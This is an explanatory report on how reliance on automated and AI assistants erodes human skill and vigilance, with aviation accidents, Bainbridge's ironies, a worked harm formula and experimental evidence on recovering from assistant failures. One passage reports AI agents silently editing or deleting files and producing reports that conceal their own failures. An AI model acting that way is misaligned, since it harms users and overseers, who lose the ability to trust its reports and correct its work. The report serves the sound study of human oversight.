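# Human deskilling under AI assistance, and what happens when the assistant fails

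## What changes when an assistant does most of the work

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Psychologists and engineers have worried about it since at least the early 1980s, when autopilots and process-control computers were taking over the routine work of pilots and plant operators. People now have the same worry about language models. The most important moment for safety is when the automation stops or makes a mistake, and a person who has done little of the task lately has to do all of it.

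On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot was flying, and two copilots were monitoring it while the captain rested. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012) describes the next four and a half minutes, based on the investigators' findings. The flight control system rejected the unreliable speed data, switched off the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a mode that no longer prevents a stall (the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle). At 02:10:05 one of the copilots said, "I have the controls."

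Within ten seconds, the flying pilot had pulled the nose up to 11 degrees. Within a minute, the aircraft had left the conditions in which it can fly safely. His colleague noticed at 02:10:16 that they had lost the speed readings, but neither pilot called for the checklist for that fault. The speed on the left-hand display returned to normal at 02:10:36, half a minute after the autopilot disconnected. When the stall warning sounded again at 02:10:51, the flying pilot added thrust and kept the nose up. Pilots typically train to respond that way to a stall at low altitude, but at this altitude the aircraft could only have recovered by descending. The recording ends at 02:14:28.

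The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident bureau, traces the accident from iced probes to the autopilot disconnecting, then to control inputs that destabilised the flight path, and then to the crew's failure to connect the missing speed readings with the procedure for them. The investigators attributed the first excessive inputs to startle. They also found, according to FlightGlobal, that a lack of training in delicate handling at high altitude "amplified" the problem. The pilot at the controls may never have properly learned to fly that aircraft by hand at that height, so the accident is not simply a case of lost skill. A French appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), after a lower court had cleared both companies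 in 2023. The legal dispute seems likely to continue.

### Terms, and three kinds of failure

The autopilot in this story is an *assistant*, an automated system, whether AI or older technology, that carries out most of the actions in a task for which a person remains responsible. The copilots are the *fallback*, the people who must do the task when the assistant cannot. The *takeover* is the moment and act of taking the task back from the assistant, and *unaided performance* is how well the person does the task without the assistant.

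Deskilling is related to *never-skilling*, in which a person fails to acquire a skill because the assistant did the work from the start. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms for medical training, along with "mis-skilling", where a learner picks up a flawed skill that passes for a sound one. It mentions a second-year resident whose AI-written note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. If that resident could once have reasoned the case through, some practice may restore the skill; otherwise, the training has to start from the beginning.

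*Complacency* means checking an assistant too little because it has usually been right. It does not require any loss of skill, so even an expert who is fully in practice can be complacent.

What a person has to do when an assistant fails depends on how it fails. In a *silent failure*, the assistant makes an error without signalling it, so the person has to notice the error before they can correct it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects examples from AI agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out many steps with little human direction. Some agents have edited or deleted files silently, and some have produced reports that conceal the agents' failures. Expertise gives only partial protection. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by researchers who have studied people working with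 AI in safety-critical settings since 2020, reports that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse.

In an *announced handover*, the assistant signals that the person must take over, but the person may learn nothing else from the signal. In the announced handover on Flight 447, none of the messages on the A330's monitoring screen pointed explicitly to the cause of the problem.

Automation can also mask a problem until it can no longer compensate, then hand over control at the worst point. *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch's 2017 review of the earlier paper of the same name, describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles short of San Francisco. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a steep spiralling dive.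 The crew regained control seconds before the aircraft would have hit the water. The investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened if the captain had flown by hand from the moment the engine lost thrust, as all pilots learn to do.

An *outage* is a period when the assistant is unavailable and the person must work alone, such as a day when a hospital department's image-reading software is down. The staff need enough unaided skill to get through the day's cases, but they don't need to detect an error or react within seconds.

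### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the later discussion goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about control rooms in industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Strauch, a retired accident investigator, places the paper in the context of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station, after which managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators to eliminate human error. He also points out that Bainbridge cited no specific accidents. She built her argument on other people's studies of operators, and some of its steps are better supported than others.

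She begins with designers, who will try to design operators out of the system if they think of them as unreliable and inefficient. But designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of operating problems. The operator also keeps the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. Mostly the operator now watches the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either calls someone more experienced or takes over. Removing the easy parts of the job can make the difficult parts harder.

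An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual control skills, which fade without practice. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made the minimum number of actions, and the output moved smoothly and quickly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge writes that the first skills to fade are judging how large a correction to make and when to make it. An experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may therefore control it like a beginner. He has to wait to see what each action does, when he could once have relied on his knowledge of the plant. If a reading then looks wrong, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last action. Correcting his own mistakes also adds to his workload.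 Something is probably already wrong with the process when he takes over, so he needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. To invent a response to an unusual fault, an operator needs a working understanding of the process, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that her readers once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. People also develop this kind of understanding only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practical exercises has little lasting effect. She records a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on skills that former manual operators had built up and later generations would not have. Decades later, medical educators took up the term "never-skilling" for this problem.

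Taking over from automation quickly is also difficult for operators whose skill and knowledge are intact. A person controlling a plant keeps a mental picture of its current state. This picture consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions already made, and it takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over in a hurry hasn't had that time and has to act on minimal information, so much depends on how much time the takeover allows.

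One of the accidents Strauch describes supports this. The captain and staff captain of a cruise ship entered the wrong sea state into its automated navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the steering limit to silence the alarms, which made the steering worse. They then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns had grown much larger. The mate disengaged the system and steered by hand, as operators learn to do in unfamiliar situations, but his steering caused widening oscillations until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Strauch sees the mate as an example of Bainbridge's unpractised operator, who makes the process oscillate. By Strauch's own account, though, the mate lacked knowledge of the settings rather than practice at steering, so recent manual practice might not have helped.

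Bainbridge thinks that only having to watch a system is harder than it looks. Studies of vigilance had shown that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. She concludes that people cannot do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and an operator will not watch a system closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

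The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If it weighs more factors than he can, and faster, he cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate to the task in the first place, it is unclear why his should prevail. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". She also describes what this report calls a hidden failure, in which automatic control can "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is past control. The 747's autopilot did much the same two years after she wrote. She describes the outage too, warning that operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays may be in serious trouble if an emergency takes the displays away.

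Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get a good deal of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work, but those who rarely have to intervene get almost none. Her "may" is appropriate, because she gives no measurements of how training needs rise with reliability. She also doubts that simulators can cover everything, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wants operators to learn general problem-solving strategies in addition to practising regularly.

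Only part of Bainbridge's argument carries over directly to AI. Her half-hour limit comes from vigilance studies, in which people watch a source where almost nothing happens. Mitchell and colleagues describe nearly the reverse for someone supervising an AI agent, which produces dense text, plans and permission requests faster than anyone can review them, until the user approves each request without much attention. Control-room operators and agent users may both miss errors, but the half-hour limit is evidence only about the operators. Bainbridge's points about unused skill and knowledge depend less on the setting, and Mitchell and colleagues rely on them to argue that the irony now applies to AI agents. Theirs is a position paper, and they call the evidence for applying it to agents "emerging".

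### Three routes of loss

The operator Bainbridge describes loses several things at once. Anyone evaluating a particular system needs to know which ones its operators have lost, because a remedy for one may not restore another.

*Distraction* is a loss of attention, and of the up-to-date picture of the situation that attention maintains, while the skill itself stays intact. If distraction is the problem, a fully practised operator will be worse at catching faults as soon as he starts working with a reliable assistant than he would be with manual control. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected system failures better while they controlled a system manually than while they monitored an automated one. Complacency is also a form of distraction, though it can deepen as the assistant keeps being right. If the operator gets the whole task back, with time to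 get a feel for it, a loss that came only from distraction should disappear.

*Forgetting* is deskilling in the strict sense, and the way to test for it is to see whether the loss grows with time away from practice. Someone who has been away from manual work for a day should show almost no loss, but after a year they may show a good deal, even when alert and warned in advance. This test doesn't work for never-skilling, because a trainee who always had the assistant has no earlier skill to lose, and has to be compared with people who learned without one. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of assistance for learner drivers, suggests that when a person and a machine share the controls, never-skilling can come about because the assistant corrects a student's wrong input and the student credits the good result to that input. Designers have mostly not considered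 such effects. *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020), an earlier paper on assistance that also teaches, complains that existing methods adapted the assistant's behaviour but ignored the person's learning.

*Distributional shift* is a difference between the situations a person learned on and those they now have to handle. It can cause even an attentive person in good practice to fail, and its sign is that performance drops only on certain cases. The stall on Flight 447 seems to be at least partly an example, since the pilot's response was the usual one for a different altitude. Srivastava and colleagues describe a milder case in racing, where a student who stays on the ideal line may take a turn cleanly but struggle to recover after drifting wide. If an assistant always holds the car on the line, the student's ordinary laps will never reveal this weakness. An assistant that works well can also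 create the shift by handling the ordinary cases and leaving the person with the unusual ones.

A single bad performance doesn't show whether someone was inattentive, out of practice or faced with something new. A pilot who has let the autopilot fly for a year may mishandle a sudden upset of a kind he never practised for any of these reasons, and quite possibly for all three. Telling them apart requires comparing the same person's performance with the assistant on and off, after short and long periods without practice, and on ordinary and strange cases.

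### The claim under examination

Many safety arrangements assume that the person meant to step in will be able to do so. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to intervene in a system's operation and override its output. But they think that supervising AI agents, as developers now build them, weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Srivastava and colleagues also treat declining skill under assistance as a safety risk wherever a person and an automated system share control.

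This suggests a much stronger claim, that safety suffers unless the assistant can do the task alone in all situations. The argument is roughly that if the assistant handles everything except a few rare situations, the person has to act in the ones he knows least, after he has stopped watching and lost practice. He will therefore do worse in them than if he had never had an assistant.

Even if every step about the person is true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the harm in the rare situations also outweighs the harm the assistant prevents in the common ones. The pair is safer than the person alone if the assistant's uncaught failures do less harm than the person's own errors would have done. "All situations" is also a very high bar. Strauch takes it as a basic truth behind Bainbridge's paper that any system can fail. If he is right, no assistant meets the condition, and the claim counts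 against the autopilot in every airliner as much as against a new AI agent.

The strong version of this claim is that any imperfect assistant causes harm. A weaker version, which may be easier to accept, is that assistants cause harm within some range of reliability, and that the danger is greatest when they are good enough for people to stop practising but not good enough to work unsupervised. The weaker version leaves open how wide that range is and whether practice can narrow it.

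## Calculating whether the person and the assistant are safer together

A short formula can compare the harm from the assistant's uncaught failures with the harm a person would do alone. The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers in the worked examples are made up, but it shows what an evaluator needs to measure.

### Harm with and without the assistant

The *failure rate*, q, is the share of tasks the assistant would get harmfully wrong if nobody stepped in. The *recovery probability*, r, is the chance that the person notices such a failure in time and corrects it. The pair therefore gets a share q(1 − r) of tasks harmfully wrong. A practised person working alone gets a share h wrong. The pair is safer when

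q(1 − r) < h, or equivalently r > 1 − h/q.

If the assistant fails ten times as often as a practised person does, the person has to rescue more than 90% of its failures for the pair to be safer than the practised person alone. If it fails a hundred times as often, the person has to rescue more than 99%. If the assistant's failure rate, q, is no higher than the practised person's, h, the pair is no worse than the person alone even if the person never rescues a failure.

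The person and assistant together have to be compared with someone who has stayed in practice, because without the assistant the person would have kept doing the whole task. Someone who loses an assistant after relying on it for two years may do much worse, and using that person as the baseline would make the assistant look safer than it is.

The recovery probability, r, is the chance that the person notices the failure in time multiplied by the chance that he then acts correctly. If each is 95%, r is about 90%. For r to reach 99%, both have to be around 99.5%. Even a pilot who always carries out stall recovery correctly will fail to recover from stalls he notices too late.

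Distraction mainly lowers the chance that the person notices a failure. It can also lower the chance of acting correctly, because someone who has not been following the task may not know its current state. Forgetting mainly affects the action. Bainbridge's unpractised operator sees that the plant is off target but corrects by too much or at the wrong moment. Forgetting can also affect noticing if the operator no longer remembers what a normal reading looks like. Distributional shift may lower either chance, but only on unfamiliar cases. How much it lowers r depends on how many of the assistant's failures are unfamiliar to the person, which could be most of them if the assistant handles ordinary cases well.

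In an announced handover, the alarm makes the person likely to notice the problem, so r depends mainly on whether they can act correctly in the time available. In a silent failure, r depends on both the chance that they notice and the chance that they then act correctly in time.

### When a better assistant does more harm

Suppose a practised person alone makes a harmful error in 1 task in 10,000. The table shows three possible assistants.

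| Failure rate of the assistant (q) | Recovery needed to match the person alone | Recovery assumed (r) | Harmful errors per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The assistant that fails on 1 in 100 tasks is far worse at the task than the person, but together they do half the harm the person would do alone, because the person catches 199 of every 200 failures. The assistant that fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks is ten times better, but its user has seen few failures and catches only nine in ten, so the harm doubles, from 0.5 to 1 per 10,000 tasks. If the user still caught 199 of every 200, the harm would fall to 0.05 per 10,000 tasks.

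Between these two assistants, the failure rate fell tenfold while the share of failures the person missed rose twentyfold, from 0.5% to 10%. If the missed share kept growing at that pace, it would reach 100% at a failure rate of about 1 in 5,900. The pair would then make 1.7 harmful errors per 10,000 tasks, 70% more than the person alone. Since the missed share can't exceed 100%, further improvements in the assistant would reduce the harm, and at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 the pair would again be as safe as the person alone. On this invented curve, adding the assistant does net harm at any failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

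The general condition comes from treating recovery as a function of the failure rate, r(q). Harm is then q(1 − r(q)), and its derivative with respect to q is 1 − r(q) − q·r′(q). Harm rises as q falls wherever this derivative is negative, which means wherever

q·r′(q) > 1 − r(q).

The derivative r′(q) measures how quickly people get better at rescuing failures as failures become more common. A small improvement in the assistant makes the pair less safe if the share of failures that people miss grows by a larger percentage than the failure rate shrinks.

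There is reason to expect r to fall with q, because people who rarely meet a failure may check less and get less practice at dealing with one. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), a theoretical study of how much work firms should leave to AI, argues that workers build skill best beside a system that mostly works but occasionally fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) draws on the same line of theory for the result that, as AI becomes more reliable, people must work a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skill constant. Neither result shows how fast r falls in a real workplace, which the condition depends on.

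A published model of nearly the same form leads to the opposite conclusion. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, multiplied the AI's error rate by the user's reliance on it, which replaces 1 − r. The reliance figures came from three experiments in which 3,502 laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with an algorithm's help. Each 10-point gain in the algorithm's accuracy raised their reliance by only about 2 points. For novice nurses on complex tasks, the predicted error rate fell from 41% with a 50% accurate AI to 9% with a 90% accurate one. Tajima concludes that there is no "dangerous middle" in which errors peak.

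This result depends heavily on people's initial reliance on the algorithm, which already averaged between about 65% and 82% in the three experiments. If people miss 65% of failures at first, that share can grow by only about half before it reaches 100%, which is too little to cancel out a fivefold fall in the failure rate. A more accurate assistant can make the pair less safe only if people catch nearly all its failures at first, which is more likely of a trained pilot than of someone guessing about a stranger's date. The experiments also tested no accuracy level between 95% and 100%, where all three assistants in the table would fall. They measured reliance as how often the final decision matched the algorithm's, right or wrong, which is not quite the chance of missing an error. Tajima's conclusion seems sound for assistants that are often wrong and users who rarely catch their errors.

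### What the strict claim gets wrong

In this model, an assistant is safe enough without rescue if it fails no more often than a practised person does. The claim that safety suffers unless the assistant can do the task alone in all situations is therefore too strong, since practised people also fail in some situations. An assistant that fails more often than a practised person can still improve safety if the person beside it is good enough at catching its failures, as with the 1-in-100 assistant.

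Relying on an assistant can make a person worse at rare tasks without making the work as a whole more dangerous. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 is of a kind the assistant always gets wrong, and it handles every other task perfectly. A practised person would fail on 2% of these rare tasks, and a person who has relied on the assistant fails on 10%, five times as often. His errors on the rare tasks therefore rise from 0.2 to 1 per 10,000 tasks overall. But if the practised person working alone would also make about 0.8 errors per 10,000 on the ordinary tasks, which the assistant now prevents, the total is about 1 error per 10,000 tasks with or without the assistant.

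The weaker claim, that assistants do harm within some range of reliability, fits the model. That range must end by the point where the assistant fails no more often than the practised person, because the pair is then no worse than that person alone, even if the assistant's failures are never rescued. Whether a task has such a range at all depends on how r changes with q.

### Wrong interventions, severity and outages

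Experiments suggest that a person and an assistant together can do worse than the assistant alone. The formula rules this out because it has no term for a person who overrides an assistant that was right. Since q(1 − r) can never be larger than q, keeping a person involved always looks harmless under the formula.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compared them using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results, making different kinds of score comparable. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from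 −0.39 to −0.07).

The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, with help from an AI that was 73% accurate at both tasks. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%.

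These scores give a rough estimate of what the people contributed. On the reviews, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and the pair 31%, so people must have turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. On the birds, the pair was wrong only 10% of the time, so people must have rescued at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred cases, an r of at least 63%. The paper's hypothesis is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If that is right, deskilling would lead people to rescue fewer failures and spoil more of the assistant's correct work.

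Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier study. Pairs of a person and an AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pairs again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need some caution. But the pattern matches the earlier study, which people carried out by hand.

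On average, people did better with an AI than alone, although the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The formula uses the comparison with the person alone. The negative figure matters when somebody proposes to keep a person beside an AI that already outperforms them, because on average the person may make the result worse. The experiments also measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, where errors are often common, and their results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects skill retention, so the comparison with people alone leaves out gradual loss of skill.

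The formula can also include wrong interventions. If w is the chance that the person turns a correct action by the assistant into a harmful one, total harm becomes q(1 − r) + (1 − q)w. The second term hardly matters when the assistant fails often. But when it fails 1 time in 10,000, a person who spoils 1 correct action in 10,000 does about as much harm as a practised person would do in the whole job alone. Tajima gets a similar result from a second version of the nursing model, in which nurses sometimes wrongly override the AI. For experienced nurses on simple tasks whose own judgement was right at most 70% of the time, even a perfect AI could not bring the predicted error rate below 10%.

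The formula also counts every harmful error equally. If an uncaught failure of the assistant does five times as much damage on average as a person's error, the assistant has to fail one-fifth as often as the person to be safe without rescue, or 1 time in 50,000 in the example. If the assistant's errors are mostly minor, it may be able to fail more often than the person and still be as safe. Severity can also change with the number of users, because one software fault can cause the same failure for all of them on the same day, while people's errors are usually more scattered.

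The calculation needs a separate term for outages, because the assistant's failure rate doesn't apply while it is switched off. If a share u of tasks falls in an outage and the person now gets a share h′ of those wrong, outages add u·h′ to the overall error rate. If 1 task in 100 falls in an outage and the person makes errors three times as often as when he was practised, outages add only 0.03 harmful errors per 10,000 tasks overall. His error rate would have to be a hundred times the practised rate to add one error per 10,000. Short outages therefore probably matter little to the average unless unaided performance has collapsed. But if a hospital loses its software for a week, the patients it treats that week face the full error rate h′.

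### Measuring recovery by staging failures

An evaluator can estimate q by running the assistant alone on past or simulated cases, and h by testing people who still do the task by hand. The recovery probability is harder to measure because a good assistant rarely fails, and accident records contain little about failures that someone quietly corrected. The evaluator can measure it directly by making the assistant fail on purpose without telling the person when. This requires a simulator or some other safeguard. The evaluator counts a recovery only if the person corrects the failure before it would have done harm, and records separately whether the person noticed it and whether they then acted correctly. Silent failures and announced handovers need separate counts, since a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

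Showing that a recovery probability is high takes many trials. If r is 0.99, the chance of N recoveries in a row is 0.99^N, which falls below 5% when N reaches 299. About 300 staged failures without a miss therefore support r ≥ 0.99 at 95% confidence, because a person with a lower r would manage such a run less than one time in twenty. With one miss, the evaluator needs 473 trials. Twenty trials without a miss show only that r is at least about 0.86, which is too low for the first two assistants in the table.

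The number of trials without a miss needed to rule out a given miss rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. The same rule applies to road tests of vehicles. According to the University of York, a self-driving car must drive 11.6 million test kilometres without a collision to show at 95% confidence that it averages 3.85 million kilometres between collisions, a figure based on German crash statistics.

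Staging failures saves time only if they happen more often than real ones. At the natural rate of 1 in 100, producing 300 failures would take about 30,000 tasks. The 1-in-1,000 assistant needs an r of only 0.9, which 29 clean recoveries can support, but those would take 29,000 tasks. Both totals are about 3/h, the number of harm-free tasks needed to show directly that the pair's rate of harmful errors is below 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who stages failures more often gets an answer sooner, but people who have just seen several failures may watch more closely than they do at work, which would probably make the measured r too high. Staging one failure per person would avoid some of this but require about 300 people, and the average might still not reveal a few who miss almost everything.

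Separate tests of a person and an AI can be used to calculate how safe they are together if their errors are only weakly correlated and the person still does the whole job, with the AI as a second check. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), which assumes weak correlation, gives an example in which the person identifies 80% of hazards and the AI identifies 60%. Multiplying their miss rates, 20% and 40%, gives an 8% chance that both miss the same hazard. But when the person reviews what the AI has already concluded, the conclusion may change what he sees.

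Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested this in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Their method, *joint activity testing*, measures how people and the AI perform together on a range of difficult cases, including ones where the AI does badly. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked with no AI help, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI annotations marking relevant data, or with both. Performing well meant giving high concern ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to the others.

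The researchers report in AI Frontiers that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The study measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from non-emergencies, so a loss of more than 100% appears to mean that they were more worried about the non-emergencies than the emergencies. Nurses on their own easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, but they consistently got those cases wrong when they saw its misleading predictions. Multiplying the separate miss rates would have suggested that the nurses would catch the algorithm's errors in those cases.

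Annotations did not significantly change the effect of the predictions, even when the marked data did not support the predictions. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether explanations help. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, but the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations.

An average score could easily have hidden the problem. If every case were either one of the AI's best or one of its worst, then on the figures above, the AI would still have improved the average as long as fewer than about three in ten cases were misleading. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the researchers draw from the study: evaluating people and AI together, and testing them across the full range from strong to weak AI performance.

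The study does not give a value of r that an evaluator could put into the formula, because most participants were undergraduates, the cases were records, and participants rated their concern rather than deciding on treatment. They used the tool only during a short exercise, so long familiarity with a reliable assistant cannot explain why they followed its wrong predictions. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient, not that they made too little effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI. Nurses who had used a mostly accurate tool for a year might do worse still, or might have learned which of its predictions to distrust. Finding out would require staging failures for people who already use the tool every day.

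## Checking whether the person still notices failures

People monitoring an assistant can miss its failures because their attention declines when little happens on the display, even if they have nothing else to do. They can also miss failures because they turn their attention to other work when the assistant is usually right, which is called complacency. Shorter monitoring shifts should help with the first problem but may do little for the second.

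### Watching, trusting and deferring

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps, one a second, and pressed a key on the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. They missed roughly 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and the miss rate rose only slightly after that.

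Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from this line of research, but it sounds more absolute than Mackworth's results, in which watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after two hours. Even in the first half hour, though, their detection rate was far too low for a job that requires catching 99% of an assistant's failures. People who supervised a simulated partially automated car for 40 minutes also got worse at spotting hazards as the drive went on. They reported high workload and stress, so watching an assistant is probably less restful than it looks.

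Much of the later work on complacency starts from an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). In it, 24 non-pilots used a simplified cockpit simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sometimes the system missed a malfunction without warning, and the person had to spot it. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

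People with the variable system detected about 82% of its failures, while people with the constant system detected only about 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. It seems to have mattered little whether the constant rate was high or low, which suggests that people relaxed more because the automation was predictable than because it was reliable.

Parasuraman and colleagues then removed the two manual tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The participants in the first experiment could therefore have seen the failures, but their attention was on the other tasks. A 1989 air traffic control experiment published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, found no loss of detection when people looked for conflicts between aircraft with a computer aid that occasionally failed. Its participants seem to have had only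 monitoring to do, so the two results are compatible.

These detection rates don't transfer directly to real systems, because even the better automation in the experiment missed one malfunction in eight, and an airliner's autopilot fails far less often. The experiment didn't measure how closely a person watches after a thousand hours without a failure. A missed failure also doesn't prove complacency by itself, since someone with three tasks can divide their attention sensibly and still miss things. To call it complacency, an evaluator has to show that the person checked less often than the likely harm justified.

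In *automation bias*, the person looks at the assistant's output, and perhaps at the evidence too, but defers to the assistant when it is wrong. The nurses in the Ohio State study did this when they saw the patient's vital signs and still followed a misleading prediction. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with help from simulated AI that favoured one racial group, and they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. The experiment controlled the quality of the résumés, so it mainly shows how far people defer, and is weaker evidence of whether they would overlook a clearly better candidate.

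*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates complacency from automation bias by the kind of error the assistant makes. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice, such as an alarm that doesn't sound, exposes complacency. An evaluator who stages only one kind of error will learn little about how the person responds to the other.

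Experience does not protect people much against complacency or automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, mostly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review found that automation bias also affects both groups, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and cannot be prevented by training or instructions. That last conclusion is a strong one to draw from the remedies people had tried by 2010. Still, an operator's seniority or training certificate is weak evidence that he will notice a failure.

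### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Looking away from a reliable assistant may be a reasonable way to save effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter who sees an AI's signal about a candidate and can either accept it or investigate, at a cost of C, and be certain of the right answer. If a wrong decision costs 1, he investigates only when the signal leaves a chance of error greater than C. If C is 0.1, he accepts the AI's view whenever it leaves him at least 90% sure.

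In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter investigates every candidate if the AI is useless and none if it is perfect, and he makes no mistakes in either case. Between these extremes, he misses some errors among the candidates he doesn't investigate, so a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions. His choice is reasonable for him because he saves more in effort than he expects to lose in accuracy, but the firm may value accuracy more than he does. The model assumes that effort always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua says that relaxing this assumption would leave the dip in accuracy but make the curve of accuracy against AI precision J-shaped instead of U-shaped.

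He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a maths-heavy software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, and the main analysis used the remaining 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

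The figures below add each group's estimated difference to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

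The clearest result is that recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. However, recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the difference seems to come from the worse AI making people look harder rather than the better one making them less attentive. The groups opened about the same number of sections in each application.

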